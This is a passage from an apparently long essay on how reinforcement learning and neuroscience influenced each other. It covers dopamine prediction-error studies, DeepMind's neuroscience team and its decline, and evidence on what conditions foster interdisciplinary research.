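The row for equal rates shows ordinary TD learning, which predicts 5 whether the reward is certain or depends on a coin toss. The other two units make different predictions only when the reward is uncertain. With many units and a wide range of ratios, researchers can reconstruct the approximate odds of each reward from the units' predictions. They call units with a high ratio optimistic and units with a low ratio pessimistic.

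### What the mouse neurons did

In the dopamine theory of the 1990s, the neurons broadcast nearly the same error everywhere, and differences between them were an unexplained detail. If the neurons instead resemble the units in the table, those differences should follow a pattern.

If a reward of 6 unexpectedly arrives after the three units have learned about the coin toss, their errors are 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, 6 − 5 = 1 and 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. The optimistic neuron should pause while the other two fire a burst. Each neuron therefore has a reversal point, the reward size at which its response changes from a pause to a burst, and this point should vary between neurons. If the neurons all made the same prediction, they would reverse at about the same reward size.

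In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested this with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The Harvard researchers recorded from single neurons in the midbrains of mice as the mice received drops of liquid in seven sizes, which varied at random. They had made dopamine neurons respond to flashes of light, so they could identify the cells more confidently than Schultz could.

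Dabney and colleagues found that some neurons reversed between the two smallest drops and others only near the top of the range. Different reversal points alone would not establish the theory, because neurons' thresholds might differ for many reasons.

More specifically, the theory predicts that a neuron that responds more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones should also have a high reversal point, just as the unit with a ratio of 3:1 settles at the highest value in the table. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists this correlation among the study's four main findings. The other three were that reversal points varied across neurons, that neurons differed in how they weighted positive and negative errors, and that the responses of the whole population contained enough information to reconstruct the distribution of rewards.

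Five of the seven people who wrote the paper worked at DeepMind: Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick, Hassabis and Munos. The other two, Uchida and Clara Kwon Starkweather, were at Harvard. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick contributed equally, and Botvinick also listed the Gatsby Unit as an affiliation. Dabney and Munos were two of the three people who developed the 2017 algorithm, so they also helped look for it in the brain.

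The paper came out in January 2020, less than three years after the algorithm. By comparison, the full dopamine theory appeared eight years after Sutton published TD learning. The gap was shorter this time partly because specialists knew by 2017 where to look for a prediction error. It must also have helped that Dabney, who had built the algorithm, and Kurth-Nelson, a neuroscientist, were colleagues. They also wrote DeepMind's article on the study, *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), whose subtitle calls the relationship between their fields "fruitful".

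The study needed people more than computers. Training programs to play Atari games takes a great deal of computing, but analysing the firing of some mouse neurons does not, so a university group could have done the analysis once the algorithm existed.

By the standard set earlier, this is a clear case of machine learning changing neuroscience. Without the algorithm, neuroscientists would have had little reason to plot reversal points against the weighting of errors. The findings had only a slight influence on machine learning, because researchers there had already adopted distributional methods that worked, and the mouse data could only give them some reassurance.

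### Do other recordings agree?

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in two monkeys, which chose between pictures that predicted a fixed-size reward with different probabilities. The researchers examined three regions of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, and selected the neurons whose firing resembled a prediction error. In one region, the anterior cingulate cortex, 41 of 213 neurons qualified.

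These neurons had different reversal points, and the differences were not just noise. The neurons' reversal points in one half of the trials had a correlation of 0.44 with those in the other half, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two sets of pictures that stood for the same probabilities was 0.41, so the neurons were not simply responding to how a particular picture looked.

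The neurons that gave more weight to positive errors tended to have higher reversal points, as in the mice. The correlation was 0.41. Measurements from single neurons are noisy, and the two halves of the data correlated at only 0.44 for the reversal points and 0.32 for the weighting, so even a perfect relationship would look much weaker than it is.

In a second experiment, four cues changed in value every five to nine trials, so the monkeys had to keep learning. Muller and colleagues used these recordings for a test that the mouse study had not attempted. If the theory is right, an optimistic neuron should respond more strongly to good surprises and also revise its prediction faster after them. A model with both asymmetries explained the responses of 94 neurons better than a model with only one or neither.

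The group found no consistent sign of the pattern in the other two prefrontal regions in the first experiment, but only 7 of 140 neurons in one region and 26 of 257 in the other carried prediction errors, too few to settle the matter. The study is not entirely independent of the mouse study, because Kurth-Nelson worked on both. Dayan was also an author. Still, the two studies used different animals, parts of the brain and tasks, which makes it harder to dismiss the original result as an accident of one laboratory's recordings.

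Harvard researchers found more evidence in a *Nature* study of mice, where they identified a circuit that tracks how much rewards vary (AZoLifeSciences, *How the Brain Uses Reinforcement Learning Beyond Just Mean Rewards*, 2025). The circuit is in the striatum, which receives much of the dopamine neurons' output and is a likely place for the brain to store its predictions.

The objections are mostly about what the pattern means. The 2020 study showed that dopamine neurons differ in how they weight errors, but it didn't explain why. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that the differences come from normalisation, a common process in the brain that makes a neuron's response level off as its input grows. Neurons that level off at different points would weight good and bad surprises differently. This would give distributional learning a mechanism,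 but the asymmetry could also be a side effect of how neurons limit their firing.

How the brain would keep the predictions separate is also uncertain. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* considers two groups of neurons in the striatum, one learning mainly from positive errors and the other mainly from negative errors. The brain could calculate a separate error for each group, as the algorithm does for each unit, or it could add the groups' predictions together and send both groups the same error. The two groups would learn different predictions either way, so finding optimistic and pessimistic neurons does not show which calculation the brain performs.

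Where dopamine neurons send their signals may matter too. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* fitted a distributional model to recordings and grouped the neurons by the part of the striatum they project to. In the model, neurons that project to two of the parts estimated rewards more accurately than the whole population did. Neurons that project to two other parts consistently underestimated rewards, so they would keep releasing dopamine even for a reward the animal fully expected. If each part of the striatum receives mostly optimistic or mostly pessimistic signals, perhaps no single part receives the full range.

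There is good evidence that neurons differ in the way the theory predicts, but less evidence that animals use those differences to make decisions. Testing that would require an experiment such as silencing only the optimistic neurons and seeing whether the animal became more cautious about uncertain rewards.

### A network that learns how to learn

The team's other well-known study was about the speed of learning. When dopamine changes the connections between neurons a little at a time, learning should be slow. Yet animals can become very fast at learning a familiar kind of problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, and in each pair the same object always hid food. After many pairs, a monkey needed only one try with a new pair to know which object to choose from then on.

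In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that the slow kind of learning can create a faster kind. They trained a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next, so it can keep a record of its recent choices and rewards without changing any connections. During training, a prediction error like the dopamine signal slowly adjusted the connections while the network worked through a long series of related tasks.

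The group then fixed the connections and gave the network new tasks of the same type. In one kind of task, the network repeatedly chose between two options with different, initially unknown chances of reward. It still learned to favour the better option, because its activity held a record of recent results and training had given it a way to use that record. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

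The network reproduced Harlow's result and several findings from later experiments on people and animals. Some had puzzled neuroscientists because dopamine neurons seemed to take account of a task's structure, which the simplest form of TD learning cannot do. In the new theory, the prefrontal cortex works out the structure, and the dopamine neurons receive predictions that already reflect it.

The team had published the machine-learning version of the idea in 2016, two years before the neuroscience paper. This order suited its rule for choosing projects, because the same network was useful as a method and as a theory of the brain. The neuroscience study is limited as evidence about the brain in the same way as the Salk model of 1996. The team compared simulations with other people's experiments, and a model that matches many results may still work differently from the brain.

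Stachenfeld worries about this problem in her own research. She often uses networks that learn in ways no brain is likely to, because they let her study what kind of information a system needs. This is reasonable if the biological details don't affect the answer. If they do, she says, she would be telling neuroscientists things that are wrong.

### After the merger with Google Brain

Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, when technology companies were racing to build better language models. In her September 2024 interview, Stachenfeld described the neuroscience team's way of working in the past tense. When the interviewer pointed this out, she said that machine learning had changed a great deal in the past year and that the team had shifted its focus too.

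Her explanation is more about opportunity than any failure of neuroscience. Researchers had shown that language models improve predictably with size, training data and computing power, and that larger models sometimes acquire new abilities. Companies therefore have a reliable way to turn money into better AI. Searching the brain for ideas might produce something better, but nobody can predict when or whether it will.

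The change extended beyond DeepMind. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Sussillo (2026) traces how the two fields diverged and asks where they might meet again. Stachenfeld notes that machine-learning researchers were also taking less inspiration from other sciences.

Stachenfeld's own work at DeepMind had already moved towards engineering. She has used neural networks to predict turbulent flow and to help design objects such as bridges and aircraft. But she described a surviving group, which she called the neuro lab, whose researchers included Maria Eckstein and Kevin Miller. They were trying to build models of brains and behaviour that predict well but can still be understood. A large neural network can often predict what an animal will do next, but researchers may learn little from it if they can't tell how it makes the prediction.

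Botvinick moved further from neuroscience. iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick* lists his later roles at Google DeepMind as senior director of research and senior adviser on technology and policy. He has since joined Anthropic, where he leads work on AI and the rule of law. He was already telling Hartle in 2019 that he wanted AI to help people cooperate and make decisions without coercing or deceiving them, so the decline of neuroscience at DeepMind doesn't fully explain his change of direction.

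### A company's priorities

Stachenfeld defends research in companies and doesn't think DeepMind failed. When a scientific problem matches a company's goals, the company can pay for it, divide it into parts and get people to work on it together. She is concerned about problems that don't match. Understanding the brain may lead to a drug or a product, but it is rarely the most direct way to either, so she sees no alternative to universities for much of this work.

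She compares DeepMind with Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, which did basic research for years before a reorganisation changed its direction. University researchers also depend on funders who may lose interest, but she says that companies can change course sooner and that universities have been around for a long time.

The Gatsby Unit also depended on a single funder, but that funder's trustees wanted to understand the brain, and Google had no comparable commitment to neuroscience. The DeepMind team had about eight years between Botvinick's sabbatical and the merger, which is shorter than the Gatsby Unit's first grant.

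Publishing may also have become harder. Nicholas Carlini, who works on attacks against machine-learning systems, left for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google Brain and then Google DeepMind. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he recalls that Google Brain was by far the best place to do open research when he joined. Willison (2025) attributes his departure partly to frustration over publishing his research after the two laboratories merged. Carlini is not a neuroscientist and came from Google Brain, so his experience shows only that some researchers at the merged company felt less free to publish.

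The company as a whole has had more trouble keeping people. Fortune (2026), citing the data company Zeki, reports that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures don't show how many were neuroscientists.

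Commercial pressure has affected even very successful scientific work. John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that he had moved to a team that develops AI coding tools before he left for Anthropic in 2026. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reports that Google has also disbanded the AlphaFold team, reassigning some members while others left. A neuroscience group with no product or Nobel Prize would have had a harder time defending itself.

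Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's CEO in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as part of a wider restructuring that followed delays to the company's models and several prominent departures. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and said he wanted more time for long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running DeepMind day to day, announced that the company would "double down" on its Gemini models, frontier research and products.

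Hassabis was a neuroscientist before he ran DeepMind, and he co-wrote the *Neuron* review, the dopamine paper and the meta-learning paper. The team probably benefited from having a leader who valued its work for its own sake. He could still argue for neuroscience in his new posts, but he no longer directs DeepMind's research day to day.

It is unclear how much of the neuro lab is left. The day after the announcement, staff learned that some teams were moving from DeepMind to Google proper, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. The CNA article does not name the teams.

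## What did each field gain from the other?

Neuroscientists gained a theory of dopamine from reinforcement learning that was precise enough to challenge, and they have been challenging it for more than twenty years. It is harder to find a method that AI owes to the brain. In the cases people usually cite, engineers either had the method first or could have reached it by another route. People who work between AI and neuroscience often describe the exchange as mutual, and The Transmitter calls it a "positive feedback loop" that has sped up both fields, but the dopamine story supports only the claim that neuroscience benefited.

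### Fifty neurons and a learning rate

Schultz's recordings showed when dopamine neurons fire more or less than usual, but not what calculation their firing reflects. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) tried to infer the calculation from the firing itself. Two monkeys had four seconds to shift their gaze to a target. They earned water if they did so during a hidden window of time, with the amount rising from 0.2 ml at the start of the window to 0.28 ml at the end. About every 100 trials, the experimenters moved the window without warning, so the monkeys' rewards kept changing.

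Bayer and Glimcher analysed 50 neurons. For each one, they looked for the weighted combination of the latest reward and the ten before it that best predicted firing just after a reward was due. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the prediction error is the latest reward minus a weighted average of the earlier ones. If the learning rate α is 0.7, the previous reward has a weight of 0.7, the one before that 0.21 and the next 0.063.

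The latest reward raised firing, while earlier rewards lowered it, with an effect that weakened the further back they were and disappeared after six or seven trials. The analysis did not assume this pattern. Reward history affected 44 of the 50 neurons, and the best estimate of the learning rate was 0.7.

The match was incomplete. Reward history explained only 29% of the variation in an average neuron's firing, and it predicted firing well only when the reward was better than the average of recent ones. When the reward was much worse, the neurons fell silent, and a neuron that normally fires about five times a second can't signal much by firing less. Bayer and Glimcher suggested that another system, perhaps serotonin, might handle bad surprises. They also warned that nearly all the bad surprises in their data were trials with no water. In 2014 Glimcher and three colleagues measured dopamine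 release in rats and found that it reflected good and bad surprises symmetrically.

The formula they fitted also has no term for the next prediction, the feature that distinguishes TD learning. The neurons fired at the tone that began each trial, but that burst did not vary with recent rewards. The experiment is strong evidence that dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, but weak evidence that it is a TD error.

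### Making rats learn what they would have ignored

*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) used blocking again to test whether the bursts cause learning. The researchers used rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on with a laser. The rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water. For the next four days, a lamp flashed with the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the lamp because the sugar water no longer surprises them.

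In one group, the laser activated the dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar water arrived. If a dopamine burst works as a prediction error, these rats should have learned about the lamp after all. The next day the researchers flashed the lamp alone. On the first trial, the laser group spent more time at the sugar-water port than two control groups did. One control group had neurons that did not respond to the laser, and the other received the laser between trials.

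This result is less solid than its fame suggests. The experiment used 28 rats, and the difference between groups over all three test trials narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). In a preliminary experiment without lasers, ordinary blocking was clear over three trials but not on the first, where the laser effect appeared.

A second set of tests was more convincing. When the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water, or gave nothing, the control rats soon lost interest. Rats that received the laser when they found no sugar water kept going to the port (p < 0.001). After the sessions with no reward at all, the difference persisted the next day with the laser off. Steinberg and colleagues also found that the laser didn't simply make sugar water more attractive, since rats showed no preference for a flavour they had drunk with the laser on.

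These experiments show that artificial dopamine bursts can change what a rat does, but they don't show what the rat has learned. Ordinary TD learning is "model-free", so it stores how good a situation is but not what will follow. A rat might go to the port because the lamp has become valuable, or because the lamp brings sugar water to mind. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three rat experiments designed to distinguish these possibilities. Cues that came before artificial dopamine bursts did not gain value. Instead, the rats learned which events followed the cues, even when none of those events was a reward.

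### Learning backwards from the reward

In a 2022 paper in *Science*, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues argued, more radically, that dopamine does not signal a reward prediction error at all. In their account, an animal works backwards from a reward to learn what came before it, whereas a TD learner predicts forwards from a cue.

Suppose a light comes on 20 times and juice follows on 10 of them, with no juice at any other time. Looking forwards, the chance of juice after a light is 0.5. Looking backwards, the chance that a light came before the juice is 1. An animal that has learned the backward figure can work out the forward one if it also knows how often each event happens:

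chance of juice after a light = 1 × (10 juices / 20 lights) = 0.5

This could save effort, because an animal encounters many sights and sounds but few rewards, and it would only need to update its memory when it gets a reward.

The group calls its model ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). In it, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning, such as unexpected juice. Once a light accounts for the juice, the signal at the juice shrinks and the light becomes the event whose causes are worth learning, so the model reproduces the shift in Schultz's recordings. To tell the theories apart, the group needed experiments for which their predictions differ. In one, mice that had never tasted sugar water received drops of it at random times. The TD error should be largest at the start and may fall as the mice come to expect drops in that place, but the dopamine response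 grew.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* challenges the assumption that more practice brings more learning. Across many conditions, mice learned from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. If one mouse gets a cue and a reward every minute for an hour, and another gets them every ten minutes, the first gets 60 pairings and the second gets 6, but by this rule they should learn about the same amount. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate would learn far more from the 60 pairings. TD learning could fit the result if the learning rate rose with the interval, but the theory doesn't explain why it should, whereas the retrospective model does.

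The best reply came from Harvard, where Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. The cue still predicted reward as reliably as before, but a smaller share of rewards followed it. Both theories predict a weaker response to the cue, the retrospective account because the cue has become a poorer explanation of reward, and the TD account because waiting has become more valuable. If the cue is worth 1 and the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.4, the error at the cue drops from 1 to 0.6.

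The Harvard group then announced the extra rewards with a second cue. The second cue doesn't change the share of rewards that follow the first cue, so the retrospective account still predicts a weaker response. A TD learner can credit the extra rewards to the second cue and leave the value of waiting low.

| Extra rewards | Retrospective account | TD learning | Dopamine response to the first cue |
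|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Announced by a second cue | Weaker | About the same | About the same |

The TD model succeeded only with a suitable representation of the time between trials, so its supporters had some freedom to make it fit. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* adds another fix to the TD account. In this kind of experiment, the mice's licking followed their dopamine response rather than the value that TD learning assigns to the cue, so dopamine may affect behaviour directly as well as through learning.

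Supporters of the retrospective model have since focused the argument on forgetting. In TD learning, a cue without its reward produces negative errors, which should erase what the animal learned. But animals that have stopped responding to a cue often relearn it very quickly. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, the original memory disappears only when rewards arrive without the cue, and this depends on dopamine release at the reward. This result is hard to explain with the simplest TD model, though a more elaborate one might treat the unrewarded sessions as a new situation and keep the old values for later.

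The two sides also disagree about dopamine ramps. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, when the TD error should be zero. With γ = 0.9, for example, correct values on the last three steps might be 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the error between each pair is 0. But if the animal's values rise too steeply as it gets closer, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the errors are 0.13 and then 0.2, which is a ramp. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that ramps appear only when the gap between trials is short compared with the trial itself, which any theory of ramps now also has to explain.

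In May 2026, Dudhabhate and Costa reviewed the dispute in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. They consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, and think it is clearest in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. They also think some results can't be reconciled with TD learning, especially those in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. They expect the field either to improve the theory greatly or to abandon it. Costa is not a neutral judge, because he has published experiments in favour of one of the alternatives. In his preferred theory, dopamine still signals prediction errors, but about many features of an event besides its value.

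### What AI took from the brain

TD learning drew heavily on psychology, as its inventors have always acknowledged, but not on dopamine research. Engineers had also shown that it worked before the dopamine papers appeared. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM described TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself and adjusting its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. The full dopamine theory came out in 1996, so it can't have been the reason engineers took TD learning seriously.

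DeepMind has advertised experience replay more than any other borrowing from neuroscience. The method trains a program again on its stored experiences. DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN calls it biologically inspired and cites research on the hippocampus. The paper also cites Long-Ji Lin, who introduced experience replay in 1992 as a way to learn more from experiences that are hard to collect. Two years after Lin's paper, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire together while it explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps.

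Biology did not determine which memories DQN replays, either. DQN picks them at random, whereas rats tend to replay places in sequence. Random choice helps DQN because consecutive frames of a video game are nearly identical, and training on them in order makes learning unstable. A later DeepMind method chose the memories with the largest TD errors, and its paper cited evidence that rats also replay some experiences more than others. This method is closer to the biology, but computer scientists had used similar priorities in planning programs since 1993. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw brought the idea back to neuroscience by using reinforcement learning to predict which memories a rat should replay.

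The case for protecting old memories is better. A neural network that learns a second task usually overwrites the first. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published elastic weight consolidation, which makes the important connections harder to change. They cited experiments in mice suggesting that the brain protects a new skill by stabilising the synapses that store it. While the network learns the second task, the method adds a penalty for each connection:

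penalty = (λ/2) × F × (new strength − old strength)²

F measures how much the first task depends on the connection, and λ sets how strongly to protect old learning. With λ = 2, changing a connection by 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.5 if its F is 10, but only 0.025 if its F is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new task mostly by changing connections that matter little to the first.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues present the biology as a source for their method, and the method does what the synapses seem to do. But they derived the formula from Bayesian statistics, by treating what the network learned from the first task as a prior belief about its connections. A statistician could have derived it without knowing about synapses. We can't tell from the paper whether the biology led them to the method or only helped them explain it. Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, both trained in neuroscience, co-wrote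 the paper, so the biology plausibly influenced the method.

Of these cases, the eligibility trace has the strongest claim to have changed reinforcement learning. It is also the oldest, and it began as Klopf's theoretical conjecture about synapses rather than with recordings of neurons.

### Citations, co-authors and language models

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to check them against counts of papers and authors. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, mapped the citations and collaborations around AI articles in neuroscience. They found a community largely confined to one part of the field's collaboration network, publishing in a small set of journals that mostly deal with AI. Many of its members had unusual backgrounds for neuroscientists. AI had added a speciality to neuroscience but had done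 little to redirect the rest of the field.

The dopamine theory looks exceptional by comparison. It spread well beyond the people who could derive it, perhaps because experimenters need only subtraction to work out its predictions.

The number of papers on AI and neuroscience is growing. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, counts 3,993 articles with authors in India between 2019 and 2024, 2,868 with authors in the United States, and 2,839 with authors in China. India's output grew by 254% and that of the United States by 57%, though the American articles received about twice as many citations each. These figures measure activity, not how much one field influenced the other. As The Transmitter points out, a laboratory that uses DeepLabCut, a program that tracks animals' movements in video, benefits from AI much as a protein laboratory does.

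Both studies concern AI's place in neuroscience. A fair test of the two-way claim would also need to measure how often AI papers cite research on the brain, and whether those citations come with a change in method. Without that data, the claim has to be judged on individual cases, and in those neuroscience gained more. It got a formula from reinforcement learning that neuroscientists still use to organise their experiments, including the ones meant to refute it, while reinforcement learning got some useful suggestions and a good deal of encouragement.

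Language models have probably widened the imbalance. Their central component, "attention", has a psychological name, but engineers developed it to help translation programs find the relevant words in a sentence. Engineers did use TD errors in training early chatbots, to work out which parts of an answer had earned a good rating. To save memory and computing, some newer methods drop the learned value estimate and compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question. Meanwhile, neuroscientists have begun to use language models as theories of the brain, comparing a model's internal activity with brain recordings from people listening to the same story.

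## Which conditions produced researchers fluent in both fields?

Even a lopsided exchange between two fields needs people who understand both. Seven conditions recur in the histories of Amherst, Fribourg, Salk, the Gatsby Unit and DeepMind, and any of them might explain why some places had such people. One is a quantity that both fields can calculate and measure, such as the temporal-difference (TD) error, which a theorist can calculate from a list of lights and juice drops and an experimenter can look for in the firing of a neuron.

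| Condition | Amherst | Fribourg | Salk | Gatsby Unit | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits with strong mathematics and real exposure to biology | Partly: computing and psychology, with neuroscientists nearby | No | Yes | Mathematics on entry, biology in the first year | Yes, but mostly trained elsewhere |
| A leader who sets the problem and leaves the method open | Yes | No, Schultz set his own | Yes | Partly: students chose an adviser and project | Partly: a loose rule for choosing projects |
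| Core funding | No, a contract with few demands | Partly: a permanent post and modest grants | Largely | Yes | Company money, until priorities changed |
| Theorists in daily contact | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to other people's data | On animal behaviour, not dopamine | Made its own | Yes, from Schultz's papers | Yes, from other UCL groups | Yes, from Harvard |
| A quantity both fields could calculate and measure | Could only calculate it | Could only measure it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
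| Later jobs for people with both skills | Few at first | Hardly arose | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the team lasted |

Salk does best on the list of conditions, but that proves little, because the list came from looking at places like Salk. The missing conditions are more useful, because if a setting did its part of the work without a condition, that part didn't require it.

### What Fribourg and Amherst did without

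The recordings came from Fribourg, even though it had no theorists on site and nobody trained in both fields. Schultz himself was open to theory. In his autobiography for the Society for Neuroscience, he says he studied mathematics because he thought the brain was too complex to understand without it, and he credits a philosophy tutor with giving him a lasting desire for ideas that unify complicated facts.

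He wanted a unifying idea, but his talks with Dickinson gave him only the Rescorla–Wagner rule. A nearby theorist might have saved him some time, but only if that theorist happened to know about TD learning.

By contrast, Barto and Sutton, who worked together at Amherst, had the temporal-difference learning equation for about ten years without producing a theory of dopamine. Barto recognised the pattern when he saw the recordings of dopamine neurons.

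### Other routes to the same theory

In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) suggested that dopamine neuron activity acts as the TD error. His chapter came out of a workshop to which Schultz also contributed, and appeared a year before the full Salk paper. Barto was still in the computer science department at Amherst. He also wrote a companion chapter, with the physiologist James Houk of Northwestern University and a third researcher, on how brain circuits might carry out the calculation.

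Barto's model has a critic, which learns to predict reward, and an actor, which chooses what to do. Both learn from the same error signal, but he saw that their synapses would need slightly different rules. Suppose a light comes on and a monkey can reach left or right. The light sends a signal to two neurons, one that would trigger a left reach and one that would trigger a right reach. The monkey reaches right and gets unexpected juice, and dopamine then spreads to both neurons.

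If synapses needed only recent input and dopamine to grow stronger, those linking the light to the left reach would also strengthen, even though the monkey never reached left. A synapse in the actor therefore also needs a record that its own neuron fired and the action took place. A synapse in the critic doesn't need this record, because the critic only makes predictions.

Houk, Adams and Barto proposed that synapses on spiny neurons, the main cells of the striatum, keep such a record by briefly becoming highly receptive to dopamine. The record would have to be very selective. According to *Models of basal ganglia*, nearly 20,000 inputs from the cortex converge on each spiny neuron, and a dopamine burst doesn't indicate which of them to credit.

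Barto's rival model was more specific than the Salk paper, which left open where the brain stores its predictions. But it was less thorough in that Barto explained step by step why the error should move to earlier events without simulating the recordings. His reference list includes Schultz's workshop paper and nothing by Montague, Dayan or Sejnowski. He may have heard about their work anyway, but the simplest explanation is that he recognised his own equation when he saw the data.

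*Value-dependent selection in the brain* (Friston, Tononi and colleagues, 1994) came close by a different approach. It simulated a network with a "value system", a group of neurons that responds to innately important events and broadcasts its response widely, as dopamine neurons do. When the simulation also let learning change the connections into the value system, a neutral cue could acquire value and then train the rest of the network. In one simulation, the network learned to tell sounds apart without any direct reward, and even with slight punishment.

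Friston and colleagues discussed how their scheme related to reinforcement learning, but they described the broadcast signal as value rather than prediction error, so it only partly matches the Salk theory. The two groups were also connected through Gerald Edelman, who worked on the value model and was Montague's other postdoctoral mentor, so either group could have influenced the other.

These three discoveries were not independent, because one came from a man who had helped develop the algorithm and another from a group with ties to Montague. Still, they make it hard to argue that the theory depended on Sejnowski's laboratory. By about 1993, anyone who knew TD learning and saw Schultz's recordings had a fair chance of connecting them. Salk's habits may explain why its researchers made the connection early and developed it most completely. But the theory's existence probably owes more to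 the match between the TD equation and Schultz's recordings, and to his willingness to show his data.

### Near enough to begin

Montague and Dayan had both left Salk before the 1996 paper came out, so if daily contact helped them, it must have helped at the beginning. The best general evidence on this point comes from the removal of asbestos from a campus in Paris.

In 1996 the French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a report on its link to cancer. The Jussieu campus contained a great deal of it, so a separate agency moved the laboratories in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard for whom they wanted as neighbours. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves as a natural experiment. He matched 39,527 papers from 1980 to 2010 with the laboratories' locations. The moves brought 383 pairs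 of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs.

Forced moves are valuable evidence because scientists normally have some choice of neighbours. Before the asbestos work, laboratories that shared a building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as those that didn't, but many may have shared a building because they already wanted to work together. Catalini compared each pair of laboratories before and after a move, which removes most of this problem.

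He found that sharing a building increased the likelihood of joint research by 3.5 times, but from a very low base. Only 0.4% of all pairs published together in any given year, and sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points. The effect took at least two years to appear.

Catalini then split the pairs by how much their keywords overlapped before the moves. Sharing a building added about 1.8 percentage points for pairs with little overlap and 0.6 for pairs with more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to mix fields, but even the larger estimate was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

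Catalini found that laboratories separated by the moves were not significantly less likely to collaborate, although they gradually came to cite different literature. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that, in general, physical proximity matters for starting a working relationship but much less once it exists.

Shorter contact may be enough to start a collaboration. Catalini describes an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned scientists at one university to share a room and exchange information for 90 minutes. Pairs who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the asbestos study, but applying for a grant together doesn't show that two scientists will go on to make a discovery together.

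The dopamine story fits both studies fairly well. Montague and Dayan shared a laboratory only at the start, and Barto came across the recordings through a workshop. New neighbours at Jussieu, though, took about two years to publish together, whereas the Salk group had a conference abstract by 1992. Sejnowski presumably helped by assigning Montague and Dayan a common problem, so they didn't have to find one.

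The Jussieu study also suggests that moving laboratories into a shared building could reduce collaboration across a campus. During the moves, laboratories did a smaller share of their work with other laboratories on campus and more on their own. New neighbours gained some collaborations, but more were lost between laboratories in different buildings.

### What happens to mixed proposals

The effect of core funding is harder to test because laboratories rarely switch to it by chance. There is good evidence about the main alternative, competing for project grants.

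Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues used these percentages to score how interdisciplinary each proposal was, from 0 to 1, with a formula that ecologists use to measure species diversity. A project split evenly between biology and art scores high. The score is lower if the fields are closely related, such as biochemistry and genetics, or if the split is unbalanced, such as a project that is nearly all biology with a little art.

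The line they fitted to the results is:

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

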